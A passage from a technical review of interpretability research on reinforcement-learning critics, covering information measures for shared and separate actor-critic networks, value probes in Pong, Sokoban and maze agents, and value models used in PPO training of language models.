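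I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log( p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if X says nothing about Y. If the features always revealed which of 200 equally common levels the agent was playing, it would be log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The table gives the change in each measure when separate networks replace the shared trunk.

| Measure | What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
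|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;L) | Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z;V) | How much reward the agent goes on to collect | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z,Z′);A) | Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z;Z′) | Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

V is the discounted reward that the agent actually collected from that step to the end of the episode, not the critic's prediction of it.

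The researchers used a nearest-neighbour estimator on 4,096 time steps, because activations are continuous and they could not simply count how often each combination occurs. For the level, the estimator finds the distance from a state to its third-nearest neighbour from the same level, then counts the states from any level within that distance. If there are few, the features separate the levels well. A high score means some function of the features predicts the level, but a linear probe might still fail. The estimator can also miss things a probe would find, because distances depend mostly on the directions in which the activations vary most.

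The 41% increase in value information seems to come mostly from the observations rather than from a better critic. Garcin and colleagues also measured the value information in the raw observations. The shared features kept 89% of this information, and the separate critic's features kept 94%. That difference is much too small to explain the 41% increase, so the agents with separate networks must also have visited states whose observations revealed more about future reward. The researchers suggest that the critic pushes the policy towards such states because its estimates are used in the policy's updates.

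The policy doesn't choose the level, so the observations contained roughly as much information about the level's identity in one design as in the other. The shared features kept 65% of that information, while the separate critic's features kept 88% and the separate actor's kept 52%.

Some of this difference may reflect the amount of training. The separate critic made nine passes over each batch of experience, while the shared network made three and the separate actor made one. In phasic policy gradient, a related algorithm, the actor's network also learns to predict value during extra training phases. That network kept about three quarters of the level information, an increase that Garcin and colleagues attribute mainly to the extra updates. Extra passes over the same 200 levels could also explain part of the critic's 35%.

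### Why value depends on the rest of the level

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. Each level has its own specifications and number of parts. At every step the agent sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, which it accepts or rejects. A correct decision earns more than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

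The policy only has to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, while the critic has to estimate how much reward is still to come. If a correct decision earns 1, there is no discounting and the agent makes no mistakes, the value is the number of parts left. It starts at 5 in a level with five parts and never exceeds 3 in a level with three, so it carries some information about the level. It also falls by 1 at each step, which links consecutive states, whereas a defect in one part doesn't help predict a defect in the next. But the value doesn't reveal whether the current part is defective. A policy that had only the critic's features would do best to reject everything, because that keeps the episode going.

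The same reasoning applies beyond the assembly line. A state's value includes the discounted value of the next state, so it depends on all the later states of a level, while the best action may depend only on something visible now. A critic therefore needs features that help predict later rewards, which might include the goal's location or the number of remaining items.

This makes a critic likely to represent outcome information, but doesn't show that it represents any particular outcome. Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct states. For a critic, that means one state for each value. In the two-exit maze, an optimal critic would represent the states with matched values identically, so no probe could recover the exit from them. On the assembly line, a probe for the number of remaining parts would be perfectly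 accurate, but only because that number is the value.

The trained critics probably encode much more than a single number, since one number could hardly identify which of 200 levels the agent is in well enough to retain 88% of the available information. Level identity is not an outcome, but a probe could use it to memorise the outcome of each level, so the probe needs to be scored on new levels. Garcin and colleagues took their measurements on the training levels and did not test for a goal, an item or any other named outcome.

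### Searching for value in Pong

In a project report on LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked inside PPO agents that play two-player Pong. They mostly studied their most capable agent with separate convolutional networks for the policy and the critic. It trained first against itself, then against both itself and its earlier versions.

The researchers trained supervised probes on each layer of both networks, using the value head's output as the label. The probes therefore test whether a layer encodes the critic's value estimate, rather than the outcome behind that estimate. A probe on the critic's last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed, because the value head computes its output from the same activations. Success in the policy network is more informative, because that network never receives the critic's output as input.

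Their other probe was trained without labels. It adapted Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds directions in language models from pairs of contradictory statements. In Pong, each pair consists of the same moment from the two players' points of view. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if the position is worth 0.6 to one player, it should be worth −0.6 to the other. The training loss penalises the probe when its readings for the two views don't sum to zero. A probe that always outputs zero would avoid this penalty, so a second term penalises readings that are too close to zero.

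With some weightings of the second term, the unsupervised probe found a value-like direction in late layers of the critic. In early layers, and in the policy network, it often found which side the ball was on or approaching. Both features meet the probe's conditions as well as value does. For example, when the ball is on the left, the probe can read −1 from the left player's view and +1 from the right player's, so the readings sum to zero and neither is close to zero.

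Value was even harder to find because the critic rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed a paddle. A direction that carried this estimate would read close to zero for most of a rally, which the second term penalises, while the ball's side gives a strong reading throughout. Reducing the weight of that term did not help much in the policy network. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the method probably needs some supervision, or a way to remove prominent features like the ball's side beforehand. They tried a normalisation step to remove them but never tested it thoroughly.

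Dumas and colleagues also report computing no quantitative score for any probe, against either the agent's value or the rewards that followed, so their evidence is animations of the probes' readings during play. Even with good scores, this critic would have been poorly suited to a search for an expected winner, because its estimate moved only after the ball had passed the paddle, when a probe on the pixels could also have identified the winner.

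A reader suggested a better test, and one of the researchers agreed. The test would use artificial positions in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing amounts. If the probe's reading changed with the paddle's position while the ball stayed on the same side, the ball's side could not explain the change.

Separate networks also prevent researchers from mistaking a neuron that both the policy and value heads use for one that only the value head uses. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied another Pong agent, whose two heads shared only three active neurons. It found that one neuron correlated with value and barely distinguished between actions, yet removing it cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. The value head doesn't choose actions, so the policy head must have used that neuron as well.

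### Reward timing, remembered targets and distances

The most direct probe of a stand-alone critic comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to output only value. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one time step to the next, so it can remember earlier inputs. The networks received the events of an experiment in which mice smell an odour and get a liquid reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. One version of the task included a reward in every trial, and the other omitted it in 10% of trials.

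An ideal observer of this task would keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each of 25 hidden states that combine the phase of the trial with the time elapsed. The belief implies a forecast of whether and when the reward will come. In the version with omissions, the observer gives the reward a probability of 90% at the odour. If the reward hasn't come by the time half of rewards normally arrive, the probability falls to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. After 2.8 seconds without a reward, it is zero. The label for a belief probe is therefore the correct forecast, not just the result of a single trial.

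Hennig and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the belief from the hidden states of 12 networks for each task, each with 50 units, and scored the probes on held-out sessions. The average R² was 0.61 in the task without omissions and 0.67 in the task with them. Before training, the same networks gave scores of 0.38 and 0.41. The researchers note that this result doesn't follow trivially from the training objective, because the networks learned to output one number and the belief consists of 25.

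Networks with only two units also estimated value accurately, but their beliefs were much harder to decode. They are a rough value-only baseline, because two units can hold little beyond what the value requires. The larger networks therefore encode more about the forecast than they need to estimate value accurately. They might still use the extra information, but their accuracy alone is not evidence that they do.

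Memory explains some of the decodability. With suitable random weights, an untrained recurrent network retains traces of recent odours and rewards. Hennig and colleagues trained only the final readout of such a network and got value estimates nearly as good as a fully trained network's. They could also decode beliefs from its activity. A probe on the current observation would therefore be too weak a baseline here. A probe on the times since the last odour and the last reward would be fairer.

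Training has a clearer effect on how the activity changes over time. When no reward followed an odour, the networks that had learned with omissions mostly returned to their resting state soon after the last possible reward time, as the ideal belief does. All the networks that had always received a reward took longer. In both tasks, every trained network took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, as the belief does. Untrained networks did not show this pattern.

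In another task, the reward was 1 microlitre in some blocks of five trials and 10 microlitres in others, and the networks had to infer the current block from recent rewards. Linear decoders recovered the task's hidden states better from trained networks than from untrained ones, and in an example network the activity between trials settled in a different place for each block. The decoded outcome here is the size of the coming reward. This result is weaker evidence of a separate outcome representation than the timing result, because a tenfold difference in reward also produces very different values, so the critic's output alone might reveal the block.

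These experiments read the activations without changing them. A recurrent critic would suit an intervention well, because its hidden state determines both the current value and the next hidden state. A researcher could edit the hidden state between trials so that it encodes the other block, then check whether the value at the next odour changes to match that block's reward.

Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, designed a critic with separate stages for memory and valuation. Their agents steer towards a target that disappears after 0.3 seconds, so they have to remember its position and estimate their own movement. The critic estimates an action value, the expected return after a particular action. In the modular version, a recurrent part receives observations and past actions, but only a later part without memory receives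 the action being evaluated. The recurrent part can therefore hold a belief about the agent and the target but can't accurately compute the action's value. Linear decoders recovered task variables accurately from both the actors and the critics. Since the target is invisible for most of the trial, a critic that encodes its position must have kept it in memory. Reward is available only at the target, so the experiment doesn't test whether decoders can detect which of several outcomes an agent expects.

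*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) probed a critic for distance to reward in a maze of nine rooms. It fitted a linear regression from the critic's features for a state and an action to the length of the shortest path to the goal. Straight-line distance is not enough to predict this length because walls block the direct route. The paper's contrastive method learns to recognise which states follow others, and its features predicted the distance with lower test error than those of a standard goal-reaching agent or a random image encoder. The random encoder is a useful baseline, but when there is only one goal, a baseline that uses only the critic's value matters more.

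### Value models for training language models

Developers also train separate critics for language models. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for long tasks in a computer terminal. The agent's critic is a second full-size copy of the model's architecture, with a value head in place of the layer that predicts words. The state is the text so far, and the reward usually comes at the end.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined such critics in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, training Qwen3 language models on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the value of an unfinished response was its probability of ending correctly. To measure this probability, they stopped 64 responses at 19 points each and had the model continue 128 to 256 times from each point. The share of correct continuations often jumped from one point to the next, but the critic's estimate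 barely moved. As training progressed, the critic became better at telling correct responses from wrong ones, while its estimates varied less within each response.

They trace part of the problem to the loss. With no discounting and one final reward R, the training target is the same at every token. For estimates v₁ to v_T with mean v̄, the average squared error is

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

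If the estimates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the response is correct, the error is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. A constant estimate of 0.5 has an error of only 0.25, even if the true probability rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Over enough responses, the true values still give the lowest loss, because each state's value is the average outcome from that state. In a limited batch, however, the second term favours flat estimates. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states and push the critic's weights in similar directions.

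To address this, they applied the loss at only three or four well-separated points in each response. This reduced the critic's error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the response, and raised the smaller model's average mathematics score from 37.6% to 45.6%.

The hidden states that enter the value head also changed. Their median effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary within one response, was 4.33 with ordinary training and 5.63 with the sparse loss. A low rank doesn't rule out a readable outcome, because one direction is enough to encode a yes-or-no label.

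In mathematics problems, an obvious outcome to probe for is the final answer that the model will give, though Li and colleagues did not probe for any named outcome. Two unfinished responses may each have a 50% chance of being correct while leading towards different wrong answers. A probe that identified the likely answer here would be detecting more than the value. It would also need an input baseline, since the text may already contain the answer.

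*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) replaces a language model's separate critic with a small probe on the policy's hidden states. The probe predicts the expected reward for a prompt. It also receives measures of the policy's uncertainty about each token, so the paper's comparison of the probe with a separate critic doesn't isolate what the two networks' hidden states contain.

Like critics, reward models output a single number, but it scores a response instead of predicting future reward. *reward-lens* (2026) breaks this score down by how much each part of the network contributes along the reward head's weights. In interventions on two production reward models, these contributions did not predict which parts had a causal effect on the score.

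## A Sokoban agent: planned moves, next target and state value

Many agents have no separate critic. In a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, the policy and the critic share every layer except the last, so a probe on the shared layers may find information that only one of them uses. Two research groups have decoded the agent's future moves from these layers and changed its behaviour by editing them. One group also decoded the critic's value, and suggested that the probe works by counting the squares the agent still has to cross.

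### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player has to push every box on a grid of walls and floor onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and +10 for finishing the level. All four targets give the same reward, so the choice of target affects the value mainly through the number of steps it takes to fill them.

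Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a Sokoban agent for two billion steps with a discount factor of 0.97. Its network has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. Every channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

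After the last tick, another layer turns the third recurrent layer's output into 256 hidden units. Separate linear layers compute the action probabilities and the value from these units. Both groups probed the recurrent layers, which feed both outputs. The agent solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set.

### Routes on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own agent of the same design for 250 million steps. They gave every square of the board two labels, which they took from the rest of the episode:

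- Agent direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box direction is the way in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The box labels, when drawn as arrows, form a route from each box to the target where it ends up. The labels therefore also contain the next target, but no single arrow shows it.

The smaller of Bush and colleagues' linear probes takes only the 32 activations at one position and has 160 weights, while the larger takes a 3 × 3 patch. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the raw observation, which describes each square with seven numbers. They fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Because most squares have the label "never", they scored the probes by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes.

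| Label | Probe input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction | One square | 80.2% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 22.6% |
| Agent direction | 3 × 3 patch | 88.5% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 46.2% |
| Box direction | One square | 86.8% | 93.5% | 87.4% | 25.4% |
| Box direction | 3 × 3 patch | 93.7% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 52.3% |

The baseline is weak because one square of the board doesn't contain enough information to work out a route. A larger nonlinear model given the whole board would do better. The result is still good evidence that the network computes the routes. A route depends on distant walls and boxes, and a probe with 160 weights can't compute it without them as input, so the network must have brought that information to the square. The larger patch also helps the baseline much more than the probes on activations, which suggests that the network stores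 most of the information about a square's label at the square itself.

The network doesn't seem to store this plan as a sequence of future moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a layer's entire grid to predict the action the agent would take one to ten steps later. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the single-square probes, but only slightly outperformed probes trained on the raw observation. So if the critic uses the number of steps left in the level, it probably has to derive it from the routes.

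### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses these labels, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. In one set of levels, the agent could take either of two paths to the part of the board that held the boxes. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets and the agent could push the fourth along either of two routes. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections.

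At every step, the researchers added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent had taken it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
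|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on average, but their success varied widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, the standard deviation over five sets of random vectors was 37.9 points, while the probe vectors' results hardly varied. Some random vectors apparently pushed the agent off the short route, which is half of what the intervention has to do.

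Box direction is easiest to decode from a single square in layer 2, but steering it works best in layer 3. Huang and Chang found a similar mismatch in their vision transformer.

These results show that the routes influence the policy. The long way takes more steps, so a critic that used the routes should have lowered its estimate as soon as the intervention took effect. Bush and colleagues measured the agent's behavior but not the critic's output.

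### Next box and next target

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same question at the same time and used two similar direction labels. They added labels for the box the agent will move next and the target it will fill next. For the added labels, the probe should output 1 on the correct square and 0 everywhere else. They took their data from Boxoban's hard levels, which an agent can't solve by greedily pushing the nearest box. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

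They also steered more precisely. Bush and colleagues added the same vector regardless of the activations already present. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that brings the probe's output up to a chosen level α. For activations h and a probe direction p, the new activations are

h′ = h + (p / |p|²) · max(0, α − h·p)

Suppose p is (3, 4) and h is (1, 0.5), so the probe's output h·p is 5. With α = 30, the missing 25 equals |p|², so the formula adds p once and gives (4, 4.5), where the output is 12 + 18 = 30. If the output had already been above 30, the formula would have left the activations unchanged. For the direction probes, the researchers also set the outputs for the other classes to zero. They tried a range of values for α and kept the one with the largest effect. The agent acts at random if α is too high, and nothing changes if it is too low.

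The average causal effect in the table is the share of interventions after which the agent acted as the edit implied. The best-case effect is the share of cases in which at least one of the three alternatives to what the agent was going to do worked without obviously making the level unsolvable.

| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
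| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would have pushed a box into a position it could never leave. The higher numbers don't by themselves support this explanation, because at least one success is more likely in three attempts than in one. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one of the three would succeed in 87% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% in the table. The same calculation for agent direction gives 20%, compared with 20.7% in the table. The average effect is therefore the better guide to how reliably a particular edit works.

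The gap between box direction and agent direction seems to reflect how the agent's plan is organised. The hard part of Sokoban is finding routes for the boxes, and these routes determine many of the agent's own steps. In a nearly empty level, when the researchers stopped steering a box after four steps, the agent immediately switched to a shorter route. The researchers suspect that editing one square leaves contradictory information on the others, which the network can use to rebuild its old plan.

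The probe's F1 of 54.3% for the next target is less informative than it looks, because a rule that marks every empty target could score higher. In a level that the agent solves, this rule never misses the right target. With four empty targets its precision is 25% and its F1 is 40%, and both rise as targets are filled. If the agent spends equally long on each of the four boxes, the rule's overall F1 is 57%. The network makes empty targets easy to find, since a single channel in its last recurrent layer marks the target squares with an F1 of 97.8%. The probe may therefore detect little more than which targets are still empty.

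The next-box score of 74.2% is clearly higher than the same rule would score for boxes. However, the agent is often next to the box it will push, so a fair baseline would also have to use the agent's position.

The next-target result is the closest these studies come to decoding which outcome the value is based on. Steering changed the agent's action in only 4.6% of cases, but this is very little evidence about the critic. The critic might use the next target even if the box routes give the policy all the information it needs, and an edit that changed the value but not the action would have counted as a failure.

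### What the value probe may be counting

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes to predict the value, using the critic's own output as the label, as with the probes on the Pong agents. Probes on the entire grid of one layer explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance in the value, depending on the layer. Probes on the activations at a single square explained between 41.0% and 79.2%.

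As in the Pong critic, a high score is almost guaranteed in the last layer. For a third probe, the researchers averaged each channel over all the squares of the board, which removes all information about position. This probe still explained between 95.2% and 99.5% of the variance, so the value can evidently be predicted without information about which box goes to which target.

An average preserves counts. If a channel is 1 on every square the agent will cross and 0 elsewhere, its average over the 10 × 10 grid is the number of those squares divided by 100. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on, and they think this count almost fully determines the value. They know from the direction probes that this information is available.

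The rewards make this plausible. Suppose that one box is left and the agent will finish in n steps. It pays 0.1 at each step and receives 1 + 10 = 11 at the last one. With a discount factor of 0.97, the return is

11 · 0.97ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 · (1 − 0.97ⁿ) / 0.03

The first term is the discounted reward for finishing, and the second is the sum of the discounted step penalties. With one box left, the return depends only on the number of steps remaining. Ten steps from the end, it is 8.36 − 0.88, or about 7.49. It is 4.65 at 20 steps, 2.55 at 30 steps and zero at about 49 steps.

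The relation is also close to a straight line, which matters because the probe is linear. Between 10 and 30 steps, each extra step lowers the return by about 0.25. If n is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 30, the best straight line explains about 99% of the variance. A probe on averaged activations could approximate this line with a weight of about −25 on the channel described above, since one more square raises that channel's average by 0.01.

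With several boxes left, the timing of the smaller rewards also affects the return, but only slightly. If the agent places its four boxes at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, the return is about 2.74. If it places the first three at steps 28, 32 and 36 instead and still finishes at step 40, the return is 2.18. In the second schedule, finishing earlier would change the return far more than changing when the first three boxes are placed.

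Counting squares can give the wrong value for two reasons. The agent may cross the same square several times and is penalized for each crossing, so the number of squares can be smaller than the number of steps. More importantly, the agent sometimes fails. When a level is locked, it walks in circles until the time runs out. With 100 steps left, its return is then about −3.17, but a probe that only counted squares would predict a high value because the agent may step on only a handful of them. The agent fails almost a quarter of the medium levels, and the probe's data came from harder ones, so the probe probably also detects whether the level can still be solved.

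Because the agent can fail, a researcher also can't infer the remaining distance from the critic's value. If the agent has a 54% chance of finishing in ten steps and will otherwise walk in circles for 100, its expected return is 0.54 × 7.49 − 0.46 × 3.17, or about 2.6. That is almost the same as for a certain finish in 30 steps. To separate these two states, a researcher would need probes for remaining distance and for success, scored on states with matched values. The value probe can't separate them because its label is the value.

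Taufeeque and colleagues hoped that the single-square probes would show a separate value for each route the network was considering. They looked at the probes' outputs on the board and found no such pattern. This is one reason they conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, predict the value of each and choose the best. The probes may get their middling scores simply because the network feeds averages and maxima of its channels back to every square at each step, which gives every square some information about the whole board.

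A researcher could check the counting idea without any intervention by adding up the squares that the direction probes mark and measuring how much of the variance in the critic's value this single number explains. The high scores of the other value probes don't show this, because those probes can use at least 64 inputs, including the number of boxes left.

### The channels that hold the routes

A year later, most of the same group inspected all 96 channels of the network's recurrent layers by hand (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They found that many can be read without a probe. For example, one channel is active on the squares where a box will move right, and another on the squares where a box will move down. They call these path channels and count 59: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions.

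The channels encode information about future moves, beyond what is currently on the board. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activation from the positions of the agent, boxes, targets and floor, and every correlation was below 20%. When they added the future movements, the average correlation for the box channels rose to 66.4%.

The first layers start a plan by activating a few squares next to each box and each target. The recurrent weights then extend these pieces in the direction of their channel, one square per convolution, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a piece of route and delete it. When two routes compete for a box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

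To test the role of the path channels, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current observation. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the larger number of path channels explains only a small part of the difference.

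Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing along the old probes' directions. The score counts a success if editing can make the agent take any of the alternative actions, so it corresponds to the best-case measure above.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
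| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The difference between channels and probe is large for the agent but within the margin of error for boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the routes, a weakness Emneby and colleagues also found in least-squares probes. The low causal effect of agent direction in the earlier study was therefore at least partly due to the probe. The weak results for the next box and next target could have the same cause, but the follow-up doesn't settle this because it doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

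### Two kinds of value in one network

The follow-up distinguishes two quantities that might be called a value. The first is the strength of the activations along a route, which targets raise and obstacles lower. The network selects the route with the stronger activations, so their strength works somewhat like an estimate of how good each move would be. The second is the number that the value head outputs.

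The strength of a route does not reflect its length, although every step reduces the reward. The researchers showed this in a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 squares between a box and its target. They started the network with both routes drawn in its hidden state, except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left out three squares from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. The agent normally takes short routes only because the network finishes drawing them first.

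Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the value head "likely counts how many squares are active in the path channels". This is more specific than the earlier suggestion because it identifies the activations the critic would use. It also solves part of the problem with repeated crossings. The network has separate channels for moves within about ten steps and for moves further ahead, so a square that boxes will cross at two different times can be active in two channels and count twice. But the claim remains a conjecture, because the researchers' analysis of the channels and weights, which found the same structure in four more trained networks, did not extend to the value head.

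If the conjecture is right, the critic computes value from a distance to reward, without using the identity of the next target. The decoded information would then also help to compute the value. The researchers judged their interventions by the agent's actions, the levels it solved or the activity of the path channels, and they don't report any effect on the value head's output.

The level with two routes would be a good place to measure it. If the box is the last one and every square takes one step, the return is 8.52 for the short route and 6.54 for the long one. In practice, the agent needs a few more steps to walk around the box at corners. When the researchers make the agent choose the long route, the critic's output should drop by about 2 if it counts squares, but stay near 8.52 if it works out the distance from the board alone.

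Most of the existing edits would test the same idea poorly. Changing the direction on one square from right to up doesn't change the number of active squares, so the output of a critic that counts them would barely change, even if it depended entirely on the routes. The edit has to change the length of the plan, as it does in the levels that Bush and colleagues designed, where the intervention replaces a short route with a long one.

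Another of their experiments keeps the board constant while the plan changes. They built levels with a corridor that the agent blocks if it pushes the nearest box straight onto the nearest target. When the corridor is 14 squares long, the agent fails most of these levels unless it is made to stand still for three steps first. During these steps the board stays the same, while the decoded route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor until the agent's first move changes. If the critic uses the plan, its value should rise from around −3 to the return of a solved level at about the same time. The timing alone would not prove that the critic uses the plan, since the network could detect the blocked corridor separately and pass this information to both the critic and the plan.

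The follow-up also offers a way to separate the critic from the policy. The success rate of 99.7% shows that the policy head depends on four channels of the last recurrent layer that hold only the next action. The path channels of that layer feed into the same 256 units. A researcher could edit the path channels only in the copy that goes to these units, and leave the copy that the network carries to its next step unchanged. Suppose the agent has one box left and a route of 30 squares, and the edit removes 10 squares from every channel that represents the route. The action should stay the same, because the four action channels haven't changed. If the value rose from about 2.55 to about 4.65, the critic would be using the length of the route.

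## Maze agents: which key, goal or reward location comes next

In Sokoban, all four targets give the same reward, so the value depends mostly on how many steps are left. In the mazes below, the reward comes from a particular place, and researchers have looked inside three agents for a representation of that place or of the next item on the way to it. In two of the agents, they edited the representation and observed where the agent went, but did not measure the value. In the third, they measured the value but did not edit the represented location.

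### The cheese-maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a Procgen maze. The network, which another group had trained with PPO, has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. It receives the whole maze as a 64 × 64 pixel image, and its last shared layer feeds a linear policy head and a linear value head. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

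During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A logistic regression predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy, using only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line.

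The regression can serve as an input baseline for anyone probing this network for "cheese or no cheese". It uses three distances measured on the maze and is more than 80% accurate, so a probe with 80% accuracy would do worse than the regression, even though it would beat 71.4%.

It is odd that the agent responds to straight-line distance, because the mazes have no loops and the discounted reward depends only on the length of the one shortest route to the cheese. The evidence that straight-line distance matters separately is fairly thin, since it correlates with the number of steps at 0.89 and leaving it out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different walking distances, and the agent is far less likely to go for the cheese when the walk is longer. Such pairs would be useful for testing the critic, which should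 give the longer walk a lower value if it estimates the steps rather than relying on straight-line distance.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels without using a probe and found 11 whose positive activations track the cheese's position in the maze. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum post that preceded the paper, they describe finding the first of these, channel 55, and setting it to zero in dozens of mazes. This made the agent slightly less inclined to go for the cheese and had no other visible effect.

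They then patched all 11 channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the policy mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

A second measurement suggests the channels are less specialised. Over all free squares of 30 mazes, patching the cheese-tracking channels from a maze with the cheese at a random location changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, and patching them from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.88%. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. So the cheese-tracking channels have more influence than the others, but most of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same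 place in both mazes. This may be partly because the cheese's position affects the next move at only a few squares, while patching can disturb the action probabilities in other ways at any square.

In the study's best-known result, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect for every square, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gave to each step of the direct route. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a strength of +1.0. These averages are per step, so they correspond to only a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of walking a ten-step route without a detour.

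The agent was easiest to steer towards squares near the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating the cheese.

Another edit used a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. If two activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the vector is (1, 1). The researchers computed it once, with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted it at every later step. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's behavior incoherent, according to the forum post. Adding the vector had no effect, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Both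 findings suggest that the vector represents the presence of cheese at a location rather than how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese in general. Adding it would then have no effect because the network already registers the cheese there.

The channels may therefore encode only what is on the screen. There is also reason to doubt that the critic's expected reward depends on them, because the cheese was always near the top-right corner in training. A critic that had learned only the distance to that corner would have been nearly right in every training maze.

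The existing edits could settle this if someone also recorded the value head's output. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.95 and the cheese 4 steps away, the value is 10 × 0.95⁴, or 8.15. If an edit moves the cheese in the tracking channels to a square 14 steps away, a critic that relies on those channels should lower its estimate to 4.88. A critic that had learned the distance to the corner would keep its estimate at 8.15, even if the mouse turned round and walked to the new square.

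### Three keys and a gem

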